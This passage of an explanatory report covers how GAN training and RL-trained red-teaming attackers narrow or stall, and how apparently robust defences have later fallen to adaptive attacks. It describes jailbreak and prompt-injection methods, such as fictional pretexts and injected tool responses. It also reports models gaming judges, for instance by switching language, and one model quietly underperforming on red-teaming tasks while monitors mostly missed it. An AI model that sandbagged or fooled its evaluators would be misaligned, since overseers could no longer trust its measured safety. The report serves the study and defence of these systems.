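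Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because it is limited by its size. The generator also doesn't have to copy its training data, since the images in its stock could all be new.

This theorem shows that such a generator would pass, but not that training produces one. It is compatible with Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that new discriminators quickly beat every generator tested, because the perfect discriminator may need more parameters than a given network has, and the generators in that experiment evidently had flaws that an ordinary network could find. A discriminator stuck at 50% may therefore be too small, or it may need more training against the current generator.

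### Collapse, cycling and loss curves

A mode is a cluster of similar data. In a set of handwritten digits, each digit might be a mode. Mode collapse happens when a generator narrows to a few kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this can happen if the generator trains for too long without updates to the discriminator. Language models trained to write attacks can narrow in the same way.

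A collapsed generator may keep producing the same output or switch between outputs. Suppose it produces only 1s. The discriminator learns to reject 1s, so the generator switches to 7s. The discriminator then learns to reject 7s and gradually stops rejecting 1s, so the generator switches back to 1s. Arora and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors, which has the same structure, to show that some games of this kind have no pair of fixed strategies at which both players would stop. In those games, the cycling may continue no matter how carefully developers tune the training.

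A GAN's loss curves are poor guides to when to stop training. In ordinary training, a falling loss means the network fits the data better, but each loss in a GAN also depends on an opponent that keeps changing. The generator's loss can rise because the generator got worse or because the discriminator got better. Both networks can improve while the curves stay flat, and during cycling the curves can rise and fall without lasting progress. A rule that stops training when both curves level off could stop at an equilibrium, a stable collapse, or a point where the gradient has vanished.

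### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, measured the variety of a generator's images without using the discriminator. Their test relies on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, and a generator with a limited stock of images will likewise produce duplicates within a surprisingly small sample.

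The tester draws a batch of s generated images, and a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs. A person then looks through those pairs for near-duplicates. The tester repeats this with new batches to find the batch size that contains a duplicate half the time. If the generator produces N distinct images with equal probability, then:

$$P(\text{no duplicate})\approx e^{-s(s-1)/2N},\qquad\text{so at one half}\quad N\approx\frac{s(s-1)}{2\ln 2}$$

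A batch of 400 contains 79,800 pairs. Dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693, gives roughly 115,000 distinct images.

Arora and Zhang got this result for DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN that they trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used the rougher estimate of 400², or 160,000. By either estimate, the generator had less variety than its training data. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000 images and is roughly consistent with the first measurement. ALI, a GAN with a different design, needed batches of about 1,000, which implies about 720,000 distinct faces.

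They also tested a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images in each class. The stock sizes below come from the formula above.

| Class | Batch with a duplicate half the time | Implied distinct images |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 1,800 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 7,100 |
| Horse | 200 | 29,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 65,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 180,000 |

The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generator was not just copying its training data. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with increasingly large discriminators. The variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theory about limited capacity, though they describe the experiment as crude.

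The calculation depends heavily on images being equally likely. If a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, even though the stock is enormous. The repeated image is still a fault worth finding, but the formula would badly underestimate the stock. The test also fails on blurry images, because nobody can tell whether two blurs show the same face. And it detects only repetition, so a generator that never produces anyone wearing glasses passes if its faces are varied enough.

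### Training a new discriminator

A more general test is to train a new discriminator after the GAN has finished training. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The evaluator mixes real images that the GAN never saw with an equal number of generated ones, trains a classifier to tell them apart using part of the mixture, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy should be close to 50%. The GAN's own discriminator is a poor substitute because it may have overfitted to this generator's quirks.

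An advantage of this test is that the evaluator can calculate its detection power. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the classifier's true accuracy is 55%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 100 images then has a 26% chance of detecting the difference, and a test on 1,000 images has a 94% chance. But if the classifier can't detect the difference, its true accuracy is 50%, and the chance of an alarm stays at 5% however many images the evaluator adds.

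When Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran the test directly on pixels, it had the opposite problem. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate against every DCGAN, whether its pictures looked good or bad, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. A test that every generator fails can't be used to rank them or decide when to stop training. So they gave the classifier features from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. This produced sensible rankings, but a classifier given only those features can't detect flaws they don't capture.

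### Fréchet inception distance

The most widely used measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), also relies on an image-recognition network. The network, called Inception, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID treats the real and the generated numbers as two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds and compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

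The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower scores are better. FID can detect mode collapse, since losing a kind of image usually shifts the mean or shrinks the spread. But very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Suppose a single feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability in real images. A generator that outputs −2, 0 and +2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 has the same mean and variance, so its FID is zero, although it never produces a correct value.

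*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. A random 10,000 of those photographs, less than 1% of the total, had an FID of 4.13 against the full set, and 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. Researchers would normally read such scores as very strong performance, but a program that replayed the same 50,000 photographs would also score 0.85.

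Other recent work adds to the list of faults:

- The score depends on how many images the evaluator uses, which *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) finds can change comparisons between models at practical sample sizes. *MIND* (2026) notes that estimating the covariance properly takes at least about 2,048 images.
- Recognition networks learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out.
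- Developers now train generators to lower the Fréchet distance directly, an approach that *AdvFD* (2026) extends. In the comparison by Vashist and colleagues, this kind of training cut one model's FID from 1.65 to 0.39 while their own measures of realism and coverage both got worse. The retrained model also produced each image in one step instead of 99, which may account for some of the loss. A second model improved on all three.

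FID also combines realism and variety in one number, so a bad score doesn't show which is lacking. Precision and recall are meant to measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close enough to some real image, and recall is the share of real images that fall close enough to some generated one. Vashist and colleagues found that the standard for "close enough" can be far too loose. They added noise to 5,000 images until the damage was clearly visible, and precision and recall both stayed at 1.00.

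Their alternative, the Chamfer distance, drops the cut-off. It consists of two averages, the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one and the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. A large second average means that some kinds of real image are missing from the generated set. The two GANs in their comparison had second averages of 62.6 and 70.7, while every other model had 60 or less. One of those GANs, StyleGAN-XL, had nearly the same FID as a diffusion model called DiT-XL/2 (2.09 versus 1.92), but covered the real images much less well (62.6 versus 53.9).

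*Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025) tested the measures then available with a set of simple checks, and every one failed many of them. The Chamfer distance is newer than that study, but it still depends on a feature network, and a generator that copied the real images used for comparison would get an excellent score for realism.

### The duality gap

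All of these tests judge the generator. To judge the discriminator as well, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, used a quantity from game theory called the duality gap:

$$\text{gap}(D,G)=\max_{D'}V(D',G)-\min_{G'}V(D,G')$$

The first term is the payoff when the generator is held fixed and the discriminator is the best one against it. The second is the payoff when the discriminator is held fixed and the generator is the best one against it. At an equilibrium neither player can improve by changing alone, so the gap is zero. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of +1 and −1, the gap is 2 whenever each player plays a single move, because every move has a reply that beats it. The gap stays at 2 as the players cycle through the moves, even though the payoff keeps changing.

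To estimate the gap, Grnarova and colleagues copy the current networks and train each copy against its frozen opponent for a fixed number of steps. They use separate data for training the GAN, finding the best opponents and computing the gap. On simple artificial data, the gap went to zero when training succeeded and became large or oscillated when the generator cycled. When a generator trained on handwritten digits settled on a single digit, the gap was flat but above zero, so an evaluator has to look at its level as well as its trend. In another run the gap stayed low until about 40,000 steps and then climbed as the generator collapsed, so developers could have used it to decide to stop before then. The gap needs no pretrained network, so it also works on sound, text and simulations of the universe. It ranked four GANs trained on CIFAR-10 in the same order as FID.

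A gap of zero guarantees that the generator matches the data only if the networks have unlimited capacity. For limited networks, Arora and colleagues construct a near-equilibrium from a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 and a mixture of a limited number of generators, each of which may produce little more than one image. Neither side can gain much by changing, so the gap is close to zero despite the lack of variety.

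The estimate can also be wrong because its searches fail. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) points out that both searches start from the current networks and follow gradients. If the gradients are zero, the copies never move and the estimated gap is zero, whether or not the GAN has reached an equilibrium. This could easily happen with a discriminator that confidently rejects everything the generator produces while accepting real data. V is already close to its maximum of 0, so the first search can't raise it much. The copied generator gets almost no gradient, so V stays near 0 in the second search too, and the estimated gap is about 0. But if the generator network can represent the real data, some setting of it would bring V down to −1.39 or lower against any discriminator, so the true gap is at least about 1.39.

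Sidheekh and colleagues add a small random change to each copy before training it, which helps it leave points where the gradient is zero. This may not be enough when the discriminator is flat for some distance around the generator's images, as in Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem. An evaluator can also start the second search from a different generator, or train the generator with the log D loss. If the new search fools the discriminator, the earlier result of zero came from a weak search.

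## Why do trained red-teaming models narrow or stall?

A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change every pixel. A language model that learns to attack another language model gets far less information, often just a score for each finished attempt. Developers train such attackers because human red-teamers can't write enough attacks to train a defender on. The attackers look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse, and a prompt injection gets it to follow instructions from someone with no authority over it. An injection is direct if it comes from the user and indirect if it is in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task.

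The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. One round works like this:

1. The developers give the attacker an objective, such as getting the defender to reveal a password.
2. The attacker writes a prompt.
3. The defender answers it.
4. A judge, often another language model, scores the answer.
5. The training algorithm makes the wording of high-scoring attempts more probable and the wording of low-scoring ones less probable.

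In co-training, the defender also learns and earns a reward when the attack fails. Developers usually mix in harmless requests, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

### When every attempt fails

A popular algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker makes several attempts at the same objective, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

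$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Aᵢ, the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. With four attempts, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are:

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
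| 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – |

If all four attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the attacker learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing when all four succeed, so training doesn't push it to find a different attack.

Larger groups help only up to a point. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 81% of groups of 16 contain both a success and a failure. At 1% the share is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 1.6%. The attacker therefore stops learning as successes become rare, which is also when the defender starts to look safe, so a long run of failures may only mean that the attacker has stopped changing.

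In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the attacker's training signal in AdvGRPO, a co-training system they built at Microsoft. Their judge gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and it separately scores the attacker's prompt for sticking to the objective and making sense. Attempts therefore get different scores even when every attack fails, but the differences favour well-written prompts, which may be no closer to working.

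They also trained the attacker on its own before co-training began. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defenders from those runs then did worse on outside tests. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, succeeded against them 32% of the time, compared with 22% against defenders whose attacker was trained first. Each figure averages three runs, and the 32% has a standard deviation of 17 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but winning easily in training was clearly not a sign of a stronger defender.

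### AdvGRPO's favourite story

AdvGRPO's best attacker got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 90% of test objectives within five turns. But Bullwinkel and colleagues read a sample of single-turn attacks and found that nearly all of them presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

One suspected cause was falling token entropy, which measures how widely a language model spreads probability across possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate that probability on fewer tokens. The team tested two remedies by training three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. One remedy gives the attacker a bonus when its entropy gets low. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rescales each update to keep entropy roughly level.

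| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average distance in meaning between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO kept entropy stable, but the attacker still used the novel-writing story. The bonus produced more settings, including documentaries and training courses, but these were still fictional or professional pretexts for the same request. A larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. Token entropy is the wrong thing to measure here, because two prompts can share almost no words and still use the same trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attacker needs a reward for trying a different strategy, but they haven't tested this yet.

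The co-trained defender was strong on some tests and weak on others. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, co-training with the larger of two attackers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 18.8% to 4.7%. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks that circulated online and mostly ask the model to play an unrestricted character, the share fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. AdvGame, a rival training method, reduced it to 10.3%. The narrowness of the attacks may explain the weakness on DAN, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this by training a defender on more varied attacks.

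Their stopping rule accounts for narrowing. They keep the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, because further training could overfit it to the attacker's few strategies. The plateau is a sensible basis for choosing a version but poor evidence of robustness, since a defender that has only learned to refuse one kind of story would produce the same plateau.

### Success can rise while variety falls

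In November 2026 Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, published *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a reproduction with different models and a measure of narrowing fixed in advance. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both of which anyone can download. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

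Attack diversity retention compares the trained attacker's variety with what it had before training. At each check, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. A separate network turns every attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and d_b is the average distance between the attacks for behaviour b. Then:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

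A value of 1 means no loss of variety. Tava's criterion for narrowing required the value and its whole 95% confidence interval to be below 0.75, while the attacker stayed effective.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Behaviours where the first attack succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, at the final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |
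| Share of successful training attacks using a hypothetical or fictional framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Judged by success rate alone, all three attackers improved steadily. By the last update, at least one of eight attacks worked on each behaviour in all three runs. Tava kept the original defender frozen and measured success against it, so the rates reflect only the attacker's progress.

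Early checks would also have been misleading. In two runs, variety rose at first, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates. No run met the criterion at round 4 or round 8.

Retention doesn't measure how many strategies remain. Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same retention, yet one framing produced 79% of the successes in Run 1, while Run 3's successes were spread over four kinds of attack. Length also affects retention. Attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to be closer in meaning even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.68 to 0.72, so variety still fell, but by less.

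Tava also ended the runs for a reason that wasn't in the plan, partly to save money, after seeing that the latest values had fallen below 0.75. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the result look more certain than it is, the kind of problem Mayo's account of stopping rules is meant to address. Because every run used co-training, the experiment can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing.

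### Halting a broken run

Tava also fixed a rule for ending a run that had gone wrong. Training halts if any of these happens:

- More than 20% of attacks are invalid in each of the last three attempts at an update.
- The share of behaviours on which at least one of eight attacks succeeds has reached 50%, and is then 10% or less at four checks in a row.
- Six updates in a row are skipped because too few attempts carry a learning signal.

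The second condition uses the frozen defender, so a drop in attack success there must come from the attacker. A halted run counts as a failure and stays in the results, so a researcher can't quietly replace bad runs with better ones.

All three runs narrowed, but none triggered the rule. Tava warns that an attacker that otherwise works may narrow without triggering it.

Narrowing can cause a stall, and the third condition would detect the stall but not identify its cause. Suppose an attacker uses one framing in 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and the defender has learned to refuse it every time. The attacker uses another framing in the remaining attempt, and that one always succeeds. Tava's attacker makes 16 attempts at each of 96 behaviours before an update, and the procedure skips the update if fewer than 64 attempts carry a signal. With these numbers, it would skip about 93% of updates, and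 the chance of six skips in a row is about 66%. The run would probably halt with an attack success rate near zero, even though anyone could break the defender with the second framing.

### Why did joint training help in one study?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that training an attacker and defender together kept attacks varied. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles. They compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker facing a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With joint training, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics, a count that gives rare ones little weight, was 4.6 instead of 1.9.

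AdvGRPO compared entropy remedies against a fixed defender, and Liu and colleagues also saw collapse in that setting, so those two results agree. The remaining disagreement comes from Tava's runs, which narrowed even though the defender kept learning, and from the report by Bullwinkel and colleagues that their co-training narrowed too.

Private reasoning may account for much of the rest. Self-RedTeam's attacker reasons privately before each attack. When Liu and colleagues removed this step but kept joint training, the attacks were less varied than in any other version they compared. Tava's attacker had no such step. Training against a defender that keeps changing pushes the attacker to change tactics, and private reasoning may help it find new ones.

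Other differences could also matter. Liu and colleagues used the REINFORCE++ algorithm, which compares each attempt with the whole batch instead of with other attempts at the same objective. If every attempt at one objective fails, training still pushes the attacker away from what it tried, provided something else in the batch succeeded. Their attacker was also rewarded for staying faithful to its starting prompt, and it had 26,000 of those prompts, while Tava used 96 behaviours per run. None of these studies varied the algorithm or the number of prompts separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

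It is also unclear how much the extra variety helped the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues list a Self-RedTeam defender on which 36.6% of DAN jailbreaks succeeded, a worse result than either of their own defenders had. Liu and colleagues report 22.2% for a defender built from the same base model, which is slightly better than Bullwinkel and colleagues' own defenders. The 36.6% and 22.2% figures may come from different versions of Self-RedTeam.

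Liu and colleagues also prove that at an equilibrium the defender answers every prompt in a way the judge scores as safe. A defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so at equilibrium it must score at least zero on average. If it scored below zero on some prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The proof therefore assumes the attacker would find any such prompt, which a stalled attacker may not do.

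### GPT-Red

The largest published attempt to avoid these problems is OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker specialising in prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target the company's web browser. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model.

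*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. In each round, the system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The threat model allows it to change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break these limits. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. It earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task, so it gains little by giving up whenever something looks suspicious.

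Testing drafts makes each attempt more likely to succeed. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, improving one attack over several queries broke more test cases than using the same number of queries for separate attempts. Testing drafts probably also helps with the missing signal, since it makes it less likely that every attempt in a group fails.

During training, the attacker's success rate against a given defender repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues attribute the dips to the defender learning to resist one strategy before the attacker found another. The pattern could also come from cycling, like the GAN generator that switches between 1s and 7s. To check, the researchers matched saved attackers and defenders from different points in training against each other. Cycling would have made later attackers lose to some earlier defenders, but later attackers were better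 against nearly every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender, did worse against others, and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies.

In preliminary experiments, self-play with one defender often left the attacker with a narrow class of attacks. If those attackers reasoned before writing, as the later ones did, then combining hidden reasoning with a defender that changes during training doesn't reliably prevent this narrowing.

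OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. An attack that works on one may fail on the next, so the attacker has to find each defender's weaknesses. Using a mix of defenders probably also preserves the learning signal, because the attacker can still break some after others have become hard to break.

To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer, which they take as evidence of varied strategies. A count of strategies would be stronger evidence, because an attack can also fail to transfer when its exact wording works only on one model. They judged the final attacker's variety by reading its output and gave no figure comparable to Tava's.

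GPT-Red's strength is better documented. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a rerun of scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers broke 13%. Some of this gap comes from being able to test draft attacks, because GPT-5.5 did much better when it could test drafts and only about as well as the humans when it couldn't. GPT-Red also fooled a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

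An attacker can stall while the target is still vulnerable. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red each attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. An evaluator with only GPT-5.5 could have mistaken that model's limit for the agent's robustness.

### Can the training attacker certify the result?

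OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested the model in several ways. The figures below are from Wallace and colleagues, except the last, which is from OpenAI.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | How it differs from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, plus unused datasets and all agentic coding tasks | Training used the weaker half and other kinds of task | Defender resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
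| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Same attacker, new scenarios | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Different attackers | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |

The drop from 84% to below 4% is less dramatic than it looks, because the 84% is a share of scenarios and the 4% is an average over attempts. An attacker that fails on most attempts may still break a scenario eventually. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives updated averages for indirect attacks of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the three versions of GPT-5.6, and notes that these aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

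GPT-5.6 improved on attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of its training, so it learned more than a list of known attacks. Still, in the hardest of these tests, the defender may have failed almost half the time. Wallace and colleagues say grading errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures.

The figure below 4% is weaker evidence, because GPT-Red supplied attacks for training and then ran the test. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and an attacker can find 90 of them. If training fixes all 90, the same attacker will find nothing, although ten weaknesses remain. GPT-Red's success against older models therefore doesn't show that it can find the weaknesses left in GPT-5.6, which are likely to be the kind it misses.

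GPT-Red had also finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It could still adapt by testing draft attacks, but it had never been trained on GPT-5.6's failures. A harder test would be to continue training GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6, preferably alongside an attacker with a different origin.

The human attacks come from a different source, but people wrote them for earlier models and OpenAI replayed them unchanged. Human attackers had broken only 13% of the scenarios on GPT-5.1, so this was not a very powerful test.

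Results from Self-RedTeam point to the same limit. Its attacker sent only one message at a time, and its defenders became hard for that attacker to beat. But X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of test cases, depending on the defender's size, compared with 76% to 88% before the extra training.

OpenAI doesn't treat GPT-Red as sufficient either. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on images, longer conversations and ordinary jailbreaks, and that people may find kinds of attack it never tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes human and external testing alongside more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which the company planned to continue after release.

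Later models also resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, puts that model's resistance to direct injections at 99.99%, but says it failed in 8.5% of indirect scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that in October OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's resistance at 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is progress only if OpenAI used equally strong attacks both times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

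### Judges that get it wrong

All of these success rates depend on the judge, which is itself a verifier that both the attacker and the defender can earn rewards by fooling. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one example, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the reply as a violation. An attacker that specialises in such cases has a high success rate but finds few real weaknesses.

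The defender can also fool the judge, which is more dangerous when a low attack success rate is taken as evidence of robustness, because successful attacks go uncounted. If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed and the judge recognises only five of them, the measured rate is 0.05% and the true rate is 1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their defender zero reward whenever it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the judge. GPT-Red's direct injections are less exposed to this problem because their training tasks use simple programmed checks, such as whether the defender revealed a PIN.

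Reading a sample of the results catches some grading errors. One competition attack at first appeared to succeed against GPT-5.6, but a person checked it and found that the judge had misgraded it. Checking the attacks that appeared to fail matters more for a claim of robustness, but there are usually far more of them to read.

Scoring a model with a different judge from the one used in training also helps. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with a judge called Qwen3Guard and scored it on several tests with another, WildGuard. It did better on most measures than a defender trained with WildGuard itself, so its gains did not come only from learning Qwen3Guard's quirks, though two judges can still make the same mistakes.

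An attacker may also hold back. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) describes a case where the model quietly underperformed and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

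## How often have apparently robust systems fallen to a later attack?

A failed attack raises the odds that a verifier is robust, but the resulting odds depend heavily on the prior odds. The history of earlier defences is a natural basis for estimating the prior odds. Researchers have re-attacked dozens of published defences, usually after the developers' own attacks had failed.

### Image defences

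By 2017 several groups had switched from trying to classify altered images correctly to trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade all ten. Five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

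The developers had mostly tested against attackers who didn't know a detector was there. One method retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for altered images, and it caught 98.5% of the images that such an attacker made. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained classifier directly and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than the undefended classifier required. The method had also been tested only on digits, and on small colour photographs this kind of detector could catch 70% of altered images only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

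Researchers call an attack adaptive if someone designed it for the particular defence under test. In 2017 almost no developers of defences tried one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers the defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as resistant to attackers with full access to the network. It leaves out two that came with proofs. Of the remaining nine, the seven that relied on gradient masking fell to attack, six completely and one partly. One team had tested a randomised defence only with single-step attacks, and a better attack cut its accuracy to 0%. Another team had measured 32.8% accuracy under attack and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". That attack proved feasible and cut accuracy to 0%.

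Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from around 2020 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and broke all of them. Nearly all developers were trying adaptive attacks by then, which should have made their results more reliable. One classifier's accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

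The mistakes in the original tests were harder to spot by then:

- Some developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.
- Some attacks maximised a quantity that could be high while the classifier was still right, so even a perfect search would have failed.
- Some attacks were too complicated. One defence scored each image with four loss terms, and its developers attacked the whole system at once without success. Tramèr and colleagues found that a single term largely decided the answer, and a simpler attack cut accuracy to 1%.
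- One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by half the full brightness range. With that much freedom, an attacker can turn every picture the same shade of grey and leave any classifier guessing. The figure should have told the developers that their attack was broken. Under a much smaller limit, a working attack left 5%.

### Language-model defences

The pattern repeated when researchers began defending language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences' developers had usually replayed a fixed list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues adapted several known methods to each defence and used far more computing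 power.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Share of test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
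| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Adapting an attack to the defence can raise its success rate. Against MELON, an automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% with information about its design.

These rates also depend on the model behind the defence. The filter results above are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise those rates, but they haven't shown this.

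Tests on GPT-5 Mini also show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence. The automated search succeeded in 75% of the same cases. A developer who added a filter to GPT-5 Mini and reran the fixed attack would have seen no attacks succeed, even if the filter did nothing.

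Even the adaptive search missed attacks that people found. Nasr and colleagues compared the two in 29 scenarios, each pairing a task with a model and a defence. The search had up to 800 attempts per scenario and succeeded in 20 of them (69%). Human participants, taken together, succeeded in all 29, including the nine that the search failed to break.

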